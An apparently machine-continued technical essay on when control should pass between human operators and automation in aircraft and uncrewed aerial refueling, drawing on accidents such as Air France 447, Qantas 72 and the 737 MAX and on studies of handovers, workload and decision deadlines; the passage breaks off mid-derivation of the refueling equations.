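When a machine fails, control traditionally passes to the human. This works well when the fault affects only the machine, since a pilot with good instruments can usually fly an aircraft whose autopilot has stopped working. But the fault may also corrupt the pilot's instruments, and faults tend to occur without warning, so the human may take over when they understand the aircraft least.

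### Four kinds of health

"System health" can mean the condition of the aircraft, its sensors, its data link or the person supervising it, and each affects authority differently.

Damage to the aircraft, such as a jammed elevator on the receiver, limits whoever has authority, whether the remote operator or the onboard computer, although one of them may be better at flying the damaged aircraft. A sensor fault affects whoever relies on that sensor, which may be the computer, the operator or both. A broken link cuts off the remote operator but leaves the computer as capable as before.

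A person's fitness to act is probably the hardest part of the system's health to measure. Pilots can be unconscious, ill, exhausted or overloaded, and no built-in test reports it. Automatic ground collision avoidance treats a pilot's failure to pull up as evidence that something is wrong, so it doesn't need to measure the pilot's condition directly.

A single health score would hide whether a fault is in the link or the sensors, which affects who should decide. A receiver that loses its link should decide for itself if its sensors are fully working. If its sensors are bad but the link is fully working, the operator or the boom operator may need to decide for it.

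### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals apparently blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight computers switched to a reduced mode that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to keep the aircraft up. The aircraft hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, and all 228 people aboard died.

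The traditional rule had operated as designed. Two copilots held full authority and control while the captain was resting. He had not clearly said which of them was in command.

Eleven seconds after the disconnection, one copilot correctly said that they had lost the speeds. The computers had also detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but the display showed no message about it. The crew instead saw a list of consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and neither copilot began the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

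The stall warning then sounded for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The warning also had a serious flaw. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the software treated its measurements of the wing's angle as invalid and silenced the warning. Lowering the nose, the correct action, made the measurements valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot responded by pulling the nose back up.

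The copilots also took control from each other without saying so. The one in the left seat took priority over the controls, and the other took it back almost immediately. Mercier and colleagues call this pattern competition, and here it occurred between two people.

The false speeds lasted about a minute at most, and the sensors that measure the aircraft's pitch still worked. Under a better rule, the computer would have held the pitch steady, set the thrust for level flight, told the crew that the speed measurements disagreed, and handed over control when a named pilot accepted it. Letting the computer fly with part of its data missing carries some risk, especially in turbulence, but for one minute of cruise that seems less risky than an abrupt handover to two pilots who had never practiced flying by hand at high altitude without reliable airspeed.

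### Qantas 72

Another A330 had a different problem eight months earlier, on a flight from Singapore to Perth. *In-flight upset* (2011), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, explains that one of three units that supply air and motion data began sending false values marked as valid. The unit probably combined the value of one quantity with the label of another.

The autopilot disconnected within two seconds, and the captain took over. His speed and altitude displays were fluctuating, and brief stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding. He compared instruments and flew by the steady ones, which worked for two minutes. Defenders of human authority have this kind of judgment in mind.

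The nose then dropped. ATSB found that the captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds and fell about 150 feet in that time. The captain, Kevin Sullivan, told AIN (2017) that he had no warning that the aircraft could maneuver violently on its own. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

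On an A330, the sidestick sends a request to the flight control computers, which move the elevators and can push the nose down to prevent a stall. These computers keep working when the autopilot is switched off. Sullivan was in command and appeared to have control, but for two seconds the computers could override him without his being able to stop them. In Inagaki and Sheridan's terms, this was hard protection applied when the situation was safe.

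The computers used three measurements of the angle of attack and normally averaged the first two. If either differed greatly from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This method removed nearly all false readings, but the ATSB found that it could not handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

The other two units worked normally throughout, so the aircraft had the information it needed to reject the false angle. The crew received a message about a fault in the motion-sensing part of the bad unit, but none about its air data or a risk to the flight controls. The unit's self-tests covered almost every potential problem but could not detect this one.

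The unit kept sending false values until somebody shut it down. The crew's most useful power would therefore have been to disconnect the unit from the computers rather than to pull against the computers' commands. Airbus issued a bulletin for crews who saw that fault message eight days after the accident, according to ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011). Airbus later redesigned the software so that false data from any one unit could not affect the calculation.

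This flaw does not justify always letting pilots overrule stall protection. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the flaw had changed an aircraft's path, and the crew of Air France 447 could have benefited from the protection they had lost.

### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both had software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wing's angle seemed too steep. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one per flight. On both flights, that sensor gave a falsely high reading soon after takeoff.

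The pilots had final authority by law and by design. They could counter the software, MCAS, with a switch on the control column, or cut power to the motor that moved the tail. But after a pilot used the column switch, MCAS waited five seconds and started again if the angle still appeared too steep, and it could repeat this any number of times. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before passing control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly.

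Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew didn't know it existed. Boeing expected pilots to recognize the movement of the tail as a familiar fault and cut power to the motor moving it. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had done that and landed safely. The next crew, who were also dealing with false warnings caused by the same sensor that triggered MCAS, did not.

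Boeing had told airlines about the problem before the second crash, and the Ethiopian crew cut power to the tail's trim motor, which also disabled their own electric control of the tail. The engines were still at takeoff thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the crew could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The pilots' manual override was nominal because it took too much force to use, just as the remote operator's override was nominal in the earlier case because of the link delay.

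Before the aircraft returned to service, the US Federal Aviation Administration required changes that amount to a better authority rule. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot push harder than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column. It also compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree, because it cannot determine which one is wrong. Losing the protection in that case is reasonable because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS.

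### Detecting a bad sensor

All of these aircraft had working sensors that could have supported a better response. The difficulty was deciding within seconds which data to believe.

Homan and Urzi warn, on their briefing's page about sensors, that complex sensors lack good ways to detect faults in real time. A vane that measures the wing's angle produces a single number, and a computer can compare three vanes and reject the odd one out. A camera that estimates the tanker's position is harder to check. Glare might shift the estimate by several feet although every component works, so a self-test would find nothing. A second camera beside the first might be affected by the same glare. A run time assurance monitor that used the same cameras would also miss the error.

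Flight tests show that a machine's estimate of its situation can be dangerously wrong even when there is no obvious fault. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) analyzes an autonomous system that could complete its task under controlled conditions but failed in conditions nobody had anticipated.

Costello and Xu, in *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification*, describe trials of a helicopter that flew itself on resupply missions for the US Marines. On at least two flights, the safety pilot had to take over because the helicopter was heading dangerously close to trees. The testers then made it wait before moving so that its computers had longer to process the sensor data, and after that they had no more trouble with its path planning. A receiver could also wait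 at precontact to give its computers more time to process sensor data.

### How much error a decision can tolerate

In the same paper, Costello and Xu ask how much an aircraft's sensors can degrade before its information is too poor for a decision normally left to a pilot. They simulate an uncrewed surveillance aircraft that supports troops on the ground and can't defend itself. The aircraft must withdraw temporarily when a hostile aircraft comes within 20 nautical miles, and leave for good when it comes within 10. Leaving too early deprives the troops of support, but the aircraft could be shot down if it leaves too late.

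The aircraft has an infrared sensor and a radar, and it combines their data into one estimated track. The hostile aircraft starts 60 nautical miles away and flies straight toward it at 300 knots. Costello and Xu measured the distance between the hostile aircraft's estimated and true positions when it was 20 and 10 nautical miles away. They asked four senior naval officers how large this error could be before the decision became unsound. The resulting limits were 800 meters at 20 nautical miles and 400 meters at 10.

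They then degraded the sensors. Each has a horizontal angle error (A), a vertical angle error (E) and a range error (R), expressed as standard deviations. Costello and Xu set each to 3, 5 or 7, in degrees for the angles and nautical miles for range, and ran all 729 combinations. From the results they derived a formula that predicts the position error in meters. With 1 for the infrared sensor and 2 for the radar, the condition for a sound decision at 20 nautical miles is approximately:

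727 > −528.3 + 57.4 A1 + 54.1 E1 + 4.7 R1 + 54.6 A2 + 61.4 E2 − 10.2 R2

The limit is 727 meters because Costello and Xu left a 10% margin for errors in the formula. At 10 nautical miles, the limit is 363 meters and the weights differ slightly.

If all six errors are 5, the formulas predict a position error of about 582 meters at the longer range, which is acceptable, and about 443 meters at the shorter range, which isn't. The same sensors would therefore be accurate enough for the decision to withdraw temporarily but not for the decision to leave permanently. Under a rule based on this result, the machine would lose authority one decision at a time as its sensors got worse.

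Costello and Xu checked the formulas on 25 new combinations. The average miss was 6.2% at 20 nautical miles and 9.3% at 10, but the worst misses were 19.8% and 30.0%, well outside the 10% margin. Whenever the formulas missed by more than 10%, they overestimated the error, which is the cautious direction. In these 25 runs, the conditions rejected every case in which the true error exceeded the officers' limits, three at the longer range and ten at the shorter one. They also rejected seven of the 15 cases at the shorter range in which the sensors were good enough. Those seven rejections matter little if someone fit to decide is available, but if nobody is, the aircraft may abandon the troops even though its sensors are good enough to continue.

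Oddly, the minus sign before R2 in the formula implies that a worse radar range measurement makes the combined track more accurate. The sign probably arises because every run used the same sequence of random numbers, scaled up or down, so the formula partly reflects that particular sequence. Costello and Xu suggest repeating the runs with different random numbers.

The limits also come from the opinions of four people about one imaginary mission. An 800-meter error would be far too large for refueling, but the method could carry over. Researchers could ask boom operators and receiver pilots how much position error they would accept at precontact and during contact, then find the sensor quality needed in each phase.

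A bigger obstacle is that an aircraft can apply such a formula in flight only if it can measure how degraded its sensors are. Homan and Urzi doubted that complex sensors could provide this measurement. The simulated errors were also random scatter of a known size, whereas the Qantas unit sent isolated false values marked as valid. A formula based on ordinary scatter would not have caught them.

### Sharing control after an anomaly

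When something fails, an aircraft can hand over some control and keep the rest. Anuradha Annaswamy, a control engineer at MIT, and her colleagues have designed ways for a pilot and an autopilot to share control after an anomaly such as a damaged control surface. They use a quantity called capacity for maneuver, roughly how much further the controls can move before reaching their limits.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a receiver's elevator can move 20 degrees and needs 5 to hold position, leaving 15. If damage halves the elevator's effect, holding position takes 10 degrees, and the remaining 10 do only as much as 5 did before. The receiver still looks steady, but it has lost two thirds of its capacity to respond to a gust. An ordinary autopilot may mask the problem by compensating until it has no elevator travel left, and then disconnect.

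In one design, the pilot notices the anomaly, judges how serious it is and passes that judgment to an autopilot that adapts its control to the damage. The autopilot keeps flying the aircraft and may follow its commands less tightly to keep some control capacity in reserve. In another design, the pilot takes over when that capacity shrinks, before the controls reach their limits.

This is a sensible division for an uncrewed receiver, because the remote operator can judge the damage and call off the refueling while the computer makes corrections that can't wait for a command over the link. The evidence comes mostly from simulations, and the approach depends on the pilot judging the damage correctly. It also helps less with false sensor data, because an autopilot that has the wrong position can fly into the tanker even with plenty of capacity for maneuver.

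### When the link is lost

When an uncrewed aircraft loses its link, it follows a routine loaded in advance, because it can't hand control to the remote operator even if the operator is fit to take over. Typically it waits briefly in case the link returns, flies to a chosen point, circles there while trying to reconnect, and eventually lands by itself or flies to a place where it can end the flight safely. In the United States, it also changes its transponder code to 7400 so air traffic controllers know it has lost its link.

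The computer carries out the routine, but authority is assigned in advance, because people choose the routine before the flight, when they have time to consider the terrain, traffic and fuel. Controllers and tanker crews can also know the plan beforehand. One such routine is the descending turn in the draft NATO concept, for a receiver near a tanker.

Such a rule suits link failures because silence is much easier to detect than false data, but it must still specify how long the silence must last before the link counts as lost. If the receiver abandons the refueling after half a second, a brief dropout wastes an attempt. If it waits 20 seconds while close to the tanker, the remote operator cannot stop it during that time. A short wait is probably safe as long as the receiver's sensors are healthy, because its computer can keep correcting ordinary drift. The limit could also be longer at precontact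 than during contact.

A link can also fail in only one direction. If commands still reach the aircraft but its data does not reach the ground, the operator may be giving orders based on outdated data. The aircraft can't detect this unless the ground station regularly confirms that it is receiving data. A good rule would treat the loss of either direction as a lost link.

The procedure for a lost link also has to cover the link's return. Suppose the operator's last command before the link failed was to continue, and the system delivers it late, when the receiver is already descending away from the tanker. Obeying it could bring the receiver back up toward the tanker, whose crew believes the receiver has left. The receiver should discard commands sent before the loss and finish the separation, and the operator should regain authority only after both ends confirm that the link works and the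 tanker's crew knows who is in command.

A routine chosen in advance may still fail if the same fault disables more than the link. An electrical failure, for example, could disable the radio and also corrupt the navigation data that the receiver needs to turn away from the tanker. Planners can prepare for only some of these combinations, so the tanker's crew should start their half of the breakaway as soon as they learn the link is lost.

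## Workload and the handover between human and machine

A remote operator with a working link and accurate displays may still be too busy to take over. Workload, another of Homan and Urzi's factors, is how much of a person's mental capacity their current tasks use. It depends on the person as well as the tasks, so an experienced operator might comfortably supervise two receivers while a tired one struggles with a single aircraft.

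Too much work makes a takeover slower and less reliable. An operator who is arranging a new rendezvous for one receiver may not notice that another has begun to drift, and even after noticing has to put the rendezvous aside before thinking about the drift. Too little work is also a problem, because an operator who has watched a receiver hold its position for twenty minutes may be looking at the display without taking much in. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports that awareness can fall both when tasks compete for attention and when the operator is bored or complacent.

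A designer therefore can't solve the problem by automating as much as possible, because the operator could be idle for most of the flight and then have to make the hardest decision without warning.

### Automation that takes tasks when workload rises

Adaptive automation here means automation that takes over tasks when a person's workload is high and gives them back when it falls. For example, while a remote operator deals with a doubtful position reading, software could take over the fuel calculations and the routes of the other receivers, leaving the operator with the decision that most needs a person.

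Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, designed software that can take control of a robot when its operator is too preoccupied to hand it over. An overloaded operator may have no attention to spare for asking for help, which is a good reason to let the machine start the handover. But the design assumes that the operator is willing to give up control, and to take it back, whenever the software decides.

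A more cautious design lets the machine only recommend that it take over. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated Rafale fighter. Participants had to strike ground targets, avoid missiles and no-fly zones, and refuel in flight after the second strike. They flew with no assistance, with an autopilot they could switch on, and with an AI system that recommended taking over altitude and heading. They could accept or reject each recommendation.

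| Condition | Mission performance | Missed strikes | Workload (out of 20) | Alertness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 64% | 33% | 14.4 | 2.75 |
| Autopilot switched on by the pilot | 81% | 13% | 13.4 | 3 |
| Takeover recommended by AI | 89% | 8% | 12.6 | 4.37 |

Workload fell and alertness rose, so the help doesn't seem to have bored participants, at least in flights of about ten minutes. But this was a small pilot study. The averages look like totals divided by eight, which would fit four people flying each condition twice. Paul and colleagues list the three flights in the order of the table, then repeat them. If participants flew them in that order, they had more practice each time they reached the flight with recommendations. The AI system could also fly the aircraft to its next goal, so the improvement may have come from a more capable autopilot rather than well-timed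 recommendations. The results don't separate the refueling from the rest of the mission.

### How software can tell that someone is busy

Task load, the number and difficulty of the tasks, is the easiest thing to measure. A ground station can count the aircraft an operator supervises and the messages waiting for a reply, but these counts don't show how hard that particular operator finds the work.

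Performance gives more direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues sent their participants questions by text message and measured spare capacity by how long they took to answer. Slow answers can be misleading, because a sensible operator ignores messages when something more important is happening. Physiological measures, such as heart rate and eye movements, don't require the operator to do anything extra, but a racing heart may come from fear or physical effort.

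Researchers also ask people to rate their own workload, usually with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire covering things like mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Participants normally complete it after the task, so the ratings can help researchers judge a design but come too late for software to use in deciding when to step in.

These measures can give different results. Mitchell and colleagues compared four levels of decision support and found clear differences in how fast participants answered the messages (p = 0.002, where p is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the level of support had no effect). The questionnaire showed no such differences (p = 0.779). Software that relied on one measure might therefore have stepped in when software using the other did not.

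Physiological measures may also fail to separate a person who is struggling from one who is concentrating. Tessier and Dehais combined heart rate with where operators looked, and how often they looked elsewhere, into a score for attentional tunneling. People in this state are so absorbed in one task that they ignore other information, including alarms. Tessier and Dehais show the score for two people whose robot began acting against their wishes. It rose to its highest level in both while they were steering by hand, although only one of them ever understood the problem. That person's score fell only after they had resolved the conflict, and took about ten seconds to return to its lowest level. The score matched what both people eventually did, but software that acted on the high score would have interrupted someone who was about to solve the problem unaided.

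### Taking over from someone who hasn't noticed

The robot experiment behind those scores shows how a takeover can surprise a busy person. Operators supervised a ground robot remotely and took manual control to identify a target. The experimenters then simulated a failing battery, and the robot started back to base. The battery icon turned from green to orange, the mode indicator blinked and changed from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "Return to base" appeared. Most operators kept trying to identify the target while the robot attempted to return.

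Mercier and colleagues tracked the operators' eye movements. Four of the 14 operators understood the conflict, taking 6, 10, 18 and 35 seconds to do so. All four had looked at the battery icon and at least one other alarm. Of the ten who did not understand it, seven had looked at some alarm, and two of those had looked at both the new mode and the words "Return to base". Most of the ten had therefore seen a sign of the conflict without working out what it meant, which Endsley would call a failure of comprehension.

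A serious objection to adaptive automation is that it acts when people are busiest and therefore least likely to notice. Researchers call the result an automation surprise.

Mercier and colleagues then tested a countermeasure with 12 people. When an operator persisted, the software replaced the video they were concentrating on with the message "Battery failure, robot returning to base" for four seconds. Ten of the 12 gave up control at once, and all 12 looked at all three alarms. In their later account of the experiments, Tessier and Dehais give one fewer participant in each. They report that 9 of 13 people failed to notice the conflict without the countermeasure, and 9 of 11 gave up control immediately with it.

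The improvement is large for such small groups, and an ordinary alarm would probably have helped less, since the operators were already ignoring three. But the message also gave the reason for the robot's behavior in plain words, which the original display did not, so the experiment can't show whether removing the video was necessary or whether a clear sentence beside it would have been enough. This matters for refueling because blanking the display for four seconds would do little harm while a receiver waits at precontact, but in the earlier example of a receiver near its limit, the operator had only 3.25 seconds to respond.

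The two people who kept control said they had understood the message but thought they had time before the battery ran out. One gave up control after 26 seconds, and the other was still steering after 50. Better information doesn't settle this kind of conflict, because the operator's estimate of how long it is safe to continue differs from the software's.

### Help that adds to the work

Decision support meant to reduce workload can increase it. Mitchell and colleagues found this in an experiment in which 12 people, most of them Air Force officers or officer trainees, each supervised four simulated uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft flew themselves, and the operator had to get them to 19 targets on time. Each participant completed two half-hour missions, one with 7 unexpected changes to the plan and one with 13.

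Three people used each of four levels of support. The lowest level had a table of targets and times. The second replaced the table with a visual timeline. The third added shading to mark periods when the operator was likely to be overloaded, and recommendations for reducing the workload in those periods. The highest level had the timeline but not the shading, and the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator, who had up to 30 seconds, vetoed the action.

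The level with the shading produced the worst results when the plan changed often. Participants saw future busy periods and tried to rearrange the whole schedule to remove them, repeatedly asking for permission to reach targets later while neglecting aircraft that needed immediate attention. People with only the table dealt with problems as they came up and did better than expected. Each group had only three people, so this is weak evidence about the exact ranking of the four designs. The problem with the shading is still plausible, because a prediction of overload gives a busy person one more thing to manage.

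The highest level had the best average score and the shortest delays. Management by exception can thus work for routine actions when there is time for a veto. According to the study's summary, this level also led to more strikes on friendly targets, but the detailed results don't support that claim. Participants made only eight wrong strikes in total, and the difference between levels was far from significant (p = 0.878). The study was too small to show whether the danger is real.

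Mitchell and colleagues also recorded how long aircraft waited for the operator. They separated delays while the operator was working on the aircraft, while it was queued behind others, and while the operator hadn't realized it needed anything. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the easier mission and 72% in the harder one, while queues accounted for only 5% and 11%.

When one person supervises several receivers, faster controls would shorten the time the operator spends on each aircraft but would do little about a receiver the operator has forgotten. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the need to stay aware of events limits how many vehicles a person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles are. That seems too strong, because an aircraft that reliably detected its own problems and requested help would remove some of the delays that occur when the operator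 doesn't notice a problem. However, it could also create more requests than the operator could answer.

### Taking control back and forth

Even if software measures workload well, it may repeatedly take and return control as the measurement crosses a threshold. A designer can reduce this switching by using two thresholds. In a hypothetical example, the software might take a task when a workload score exceeds 70 and return it only after the score has stayed below 50 for 20 seconds. This prevents small fluctuations from causing repeated switches, but it doesn't stop an operator who disagrees from taking the task back immediately.

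In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022), Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues tested a way to reduce these conflicts over control. Thirteen people drove a simulated robot through a disaster site and explored two areas, sometimes while solving puzzles about rotated shapes. The operator and the software could each switch the robot between manual driving and autonomy.

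The comparison system, based on the design by Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, switched control when the robot's motion differed too much from what an expert planner would have done. It could misclassify exploration as bad driving. When an operator slowed down to look at something, the robot moved more slowly than the planner would have driven it, so the software took control, the operator took it back, and the cycle repeated.

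The new system also used a webcam to estimate whether the operator was looking at the screen, and it estimated whether they were deliberately exploring something. It applied seven rules in order of importance and followed the first that fitted the situation. If the operator looked away while driving a moving robot, the software took over. If the operator was watching and exploring, the software left them in control even if the robot's motion looked inefficient. It considered the quality of the driving only after these checks.

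| Average per trial | Earlier system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by experimenters | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Conflicts reported by participants | 9.00 | 3.85 |
| Switches of control, by either party | 28.15 | 16.38 |
| Switches started by the software | 11.62 | 5.54 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |

Each participant used both systems, and Panagopoulos and colleagues varied the order, so practice probably doesn't explain the difference. Ten participants had no collisions with the new system, and five had none with the earlier one. The paper gives the p-value for collisions as 0.23, which would not be significant, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.023, so 0.23 is apparently a misprint.

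Neither questionnaire ratings of workload nor the time to finish changed significantly. The software seems to have helped mainly by interrupting less often when the operator had a good reason to be in control. Operators also switched control less, about 11 times per trial instead of 17, presumably because they had fewer interruptions to reverse. But the new system checked both attention and intention, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

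Control still changed hands about every 17 seconds, which would be far too often for a receiver behind a tanker. The rule that left an exploring operator in control would also be dangerous there if it took priority over collision avoidance. A refueling system could use ranked rules, but it would need a different ranking.

### The steps of a handover

A handover can fail even when the computer is programmed to hand over a decision and the operator is willing to take it. Suppose a receiver is waiting at precontact and its two position sensors disagree. The computer can hold the aircraft steady, but the remote operator must decide whether to continue refueling. A complete handover of that decision has five steps, plus a fallback.

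| Step | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The current holder asks for a particular decision and gives the reason and deadline | A message reports the disagreement and asks the operator to decide within 30 seconds |
| Orientation | The other party works out what is going on | The operator compares the readings and asks the boom operator what the receiver is doing |
| Acceptance | The other party explicitly agrees to decide | The operator presses a key to accept |
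| Transfer | The software changes whose command counts | Only the operator can now order the receiver forward, while the computer keeps it steady |
| Confirmation | Everyone affected learns who has the decision | The ground station and the tanker both show that the operator has it |
| Fallback | A prearranged action follows if nobody accepts in time | The receiver moves back to the transition point |

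An operator's silence should not count as acceptance of a handover request. An operator who does nothing may be considering the request, may be unconscious, or may never have received it. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected without requiring either copilot to show that they understood what had gone wrong.

*Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes planning software that looks ahead for situations the machine can't handle, warns the person in advance and explains the reason. Sometimes the software could avoid the handover by finding another route. If the person didn't respond, the machine could take over. The paper gives no experimental results, and the approach would help only with problems the software can predict.

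Studies of drivers give some evidence for early warnings. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen et al., 2024) describes one in which a sound 20 seconds before the request led drivers to brake sooner. In another, drivers reacted faster when they had five seconds to take over than when they had seven, but they drove worse. A quick reaction is therefore poor evidence that a driver is ready to decide, since the driver may only have grabbed the wheel.

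Gundappa and colleagues ran an online experiment on requests from a drone. Participants chose the right response more often when the drone's display highlighted the important readings and a voice gave the reason for the request, such as strong wind at high altitude. Shortening the spoken sentence to "Strong wind! High altitude!" saved about a second of speech but made participants neither faster nor more accurate. Highlighting each reading only as the voice mentioned it slowed them down. It seems better to show all the relevant information at once and let people read it in any order.

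The experiment allowed 10 seconds for the request and up to 7 more for the response, so requests like these suit precontact, where the receiver can wait.

### How long the machine should wait for an answer

The fallback needs a deadline, but a badly chosen one can do as much harm as having none. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), learned this from software assistants that arranged meetings for their research group at the University of Southern California. An early version sometimes waited indefinitely for its user to say whether they would attend, while everyone else sat in the meeting room. The researchers then had the assistant decide for itself after five minutes without an answer. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting because its user hadn't answered. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at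 a time.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of who gets the decision and for how long. In their notation, H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide and then passes the decision to the software agent. A strategy can also include an action, D, such as postponing the meeting, that allows more time for the decision but has a drawback.

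To compare strategies, their model uses the quality of each party's decision, the probability of an answer at each moment, the cost of waiting, and the cost and benefit of buying time. If the human has the decision until time T and the machine then acts at once, the expected value is:

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Q_M − W(T)]

Q_H and Q_M are the values of the human's and the machine's decisions, which this simplified version holds constant. W(t) is the total value lost by waiting until time t. The function p(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, and S(T) is the probability that no answer has come by time T. The integral covers the cases where the human answers in time, and the rest of the formula covers the cases where the machine has to decide.

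The best deadline is the value of T that makes EU(T) as large as possible. If answers arrive at a constant rate r, and each further second of waiting costs more than the one before, setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule. The machine should wait as long as:

r × (Q_H − Q_M) > the cost of waiting per second

The left side is what another second of waiting is worth: the chance that the human answers, times the improvement if they do.

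Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operator's answer is worth 1.0 and the machine's is worth 0.7. The operator's answer arrives at a rate of 0.25 per second, and waiting at time t loses value at a rate of 0.02t per second. The expected gain from waiting is 0.25 × (1.0 − 0.7) = 0.075 per second. The loss reaches that rate when 0.02t = 0.075, so the machine should act at 3.75 seconds. The probability that the operator has answered by then is 1 − e^(−0.25 × 3.75), or about 0.61.

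This strategy has an expected value of about 0.81, compared with 0.70 if the machine acts immediately and 0.68 if it waits indefinitely for the operator. Always waiting is the worst of the three, even though the operator is the better decision-maker and the operator's answer does not get worse with time.

Workload affects both the speed and the quality of an operator's answer. The table shows how the deadline changes if a busy operator answers at a rate of 0.10 per second, gives an answer worth only 0.8, or does both.

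| Operator | Rate of answers | Value of the answer | Machine acts at | Chance of an answer by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.25 per second | 1.0 | 3.75 s | 61% |
| Slow | 0.10 per second | 1.0 | 1.5 s | 14% |
| Fast but distracted | 0.25 per second | 0.8 | 1.25 s | 27% |
| Slow and distracted | 0.10 per second | 0.8 | 0.5 s | 5% |

Under these assumptions, the machine should give a slow operator less time to respond, because each extra second carries the same penalty as before and is less likely to bring an answer.

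The constant rate is the least realistic assumption, because it allows the operator to answer immediately. The request has to cross the link, and the operator has to read it. If no answer can arrive in the first two seconds and the other numbers stay the same, the best strategy that involves waiting is worth about 0.69, and the machine should act at once. A designer therefore needs to measure the whole spread of response times, including the shortest.

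Making more time for the decision may be better than either waiting for the operator or letting the aircraft decide. In refueling, the receiver could do this by dropping back to precontact and asking the operator from there. This is better than the 3.75-second deadline if the penalty for dropping back is less than about 0.19, assuming that waiting at precontact adds almost no penalty and the operator's answer still has a value of 1.0. The penalty is likely to be that low unless the receiver is short of fuel.

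Scerri and colleagues used software based on the model for months, and it made thousands of decisions about when to consult a user and when to act on its own. Users sometimes wanted firmer control than the model gave them, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions or require the software to consult them. Mercier and colleagues doubt that the approach suits safety-critical systems, because it is hard to prove how software that learns will behave in an unexpected situation. This is a good objection to an aircraft that revises its own deadlines in flight, but it is weaker if engineers use the model beforehand to choose a fixed deadline for each phase of the refueling.

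*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such models to govern when AI agents act, ask for permission or return control. One example is again a calendar assistant that has to determine which meetings it may move without asking. Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests for approval burden people, and that asking is useless if the person lacks the time, context or expertise to answer. The proposal is untested, but the warning fits experience with the earlier assistants.

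A deadline also doesn't settle how to handle an answer that arrives just after it. The strategy H(5)A ends with the machine's decision. If a receiver has already started to withdraw, the software should treat a late order to continue like one delayed by a lost link, and finish the withdrawal. It could then tell the operator that the answer came too late and let them decide again at precontact.

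## Writing an authority rule and checking it

A receiver's software can discard an order that arrives too late, but an order that arrives in time can still be dangerous. For example, a remote operator might order the receiver forward just as the tanker slows down. Before anyone can write a rule for that case, the computer needs a way to recognize the unsafe order while there is still time to do something else.

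Ding, Sprinkle and colleagues (2008) worked on this problem for boom refueling in *Reachability Calculations for Automated Aerial Refueling*. The Air Force Research Laboratory supported the work through a contract with Boeing, and Ding and colleagues trace many of their ideas to yearly meetings that David Homan, co-author of the laboratory's briefing, held at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. The paper's complaint is much the same as the briefing's, that humans hold almost all the decision authority in safety-critical maneuvers, which makes controlling many aircraft inefficient and leaves a lot of room for human error.

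### Refueling as a set of maneuvers

The model has a tanker with a human pilot and boom operator, and one uncrewed receiver that starts in formation behind and to the right of the tanker. The receiver moves between seven waypoints using six maneuvers.

| Maneuver | What the receiver does |
|---|---|
| Detach 1 | Leaves the formation for a position slightly behind the tanker and to its right |
| Precontact | Banks left to a position directly behind the tanker |
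| Contact | Approaches from behind so that the boom operator can connect the boom |
| Postcontact | Slows down and moves away after the boom operator disconnects |
| Detach 2 | Banks right to a position directly behind the formation |
| Rejoin | Speeds up and rejoins the formation |

The human operator starts each maneuver with a command. A "fall back" command, issued for reasons such as turbulence or a boom fault, stops the maneuver and returns the receiver to the waypoint it came from.

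A receiver that has strayed too close to the tanker also has four escape modes. It can move to a position behind the tanker on the left, behind it on the right, straight behind it, or in front of it.

Ding and colleagues describe the situation at any moment with three variables: how far ahead of the receiver the tanker is (x₁), how far it is to the side (x₂), and the difference between the two headings (x₃). These change as follows:

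dx₁/dt = −u₁ + v₀ cos x₃ + u₂x₂

dx₂/dt = v₀ sin x₃ − u₂x₁

dx₃/dt = −u₂

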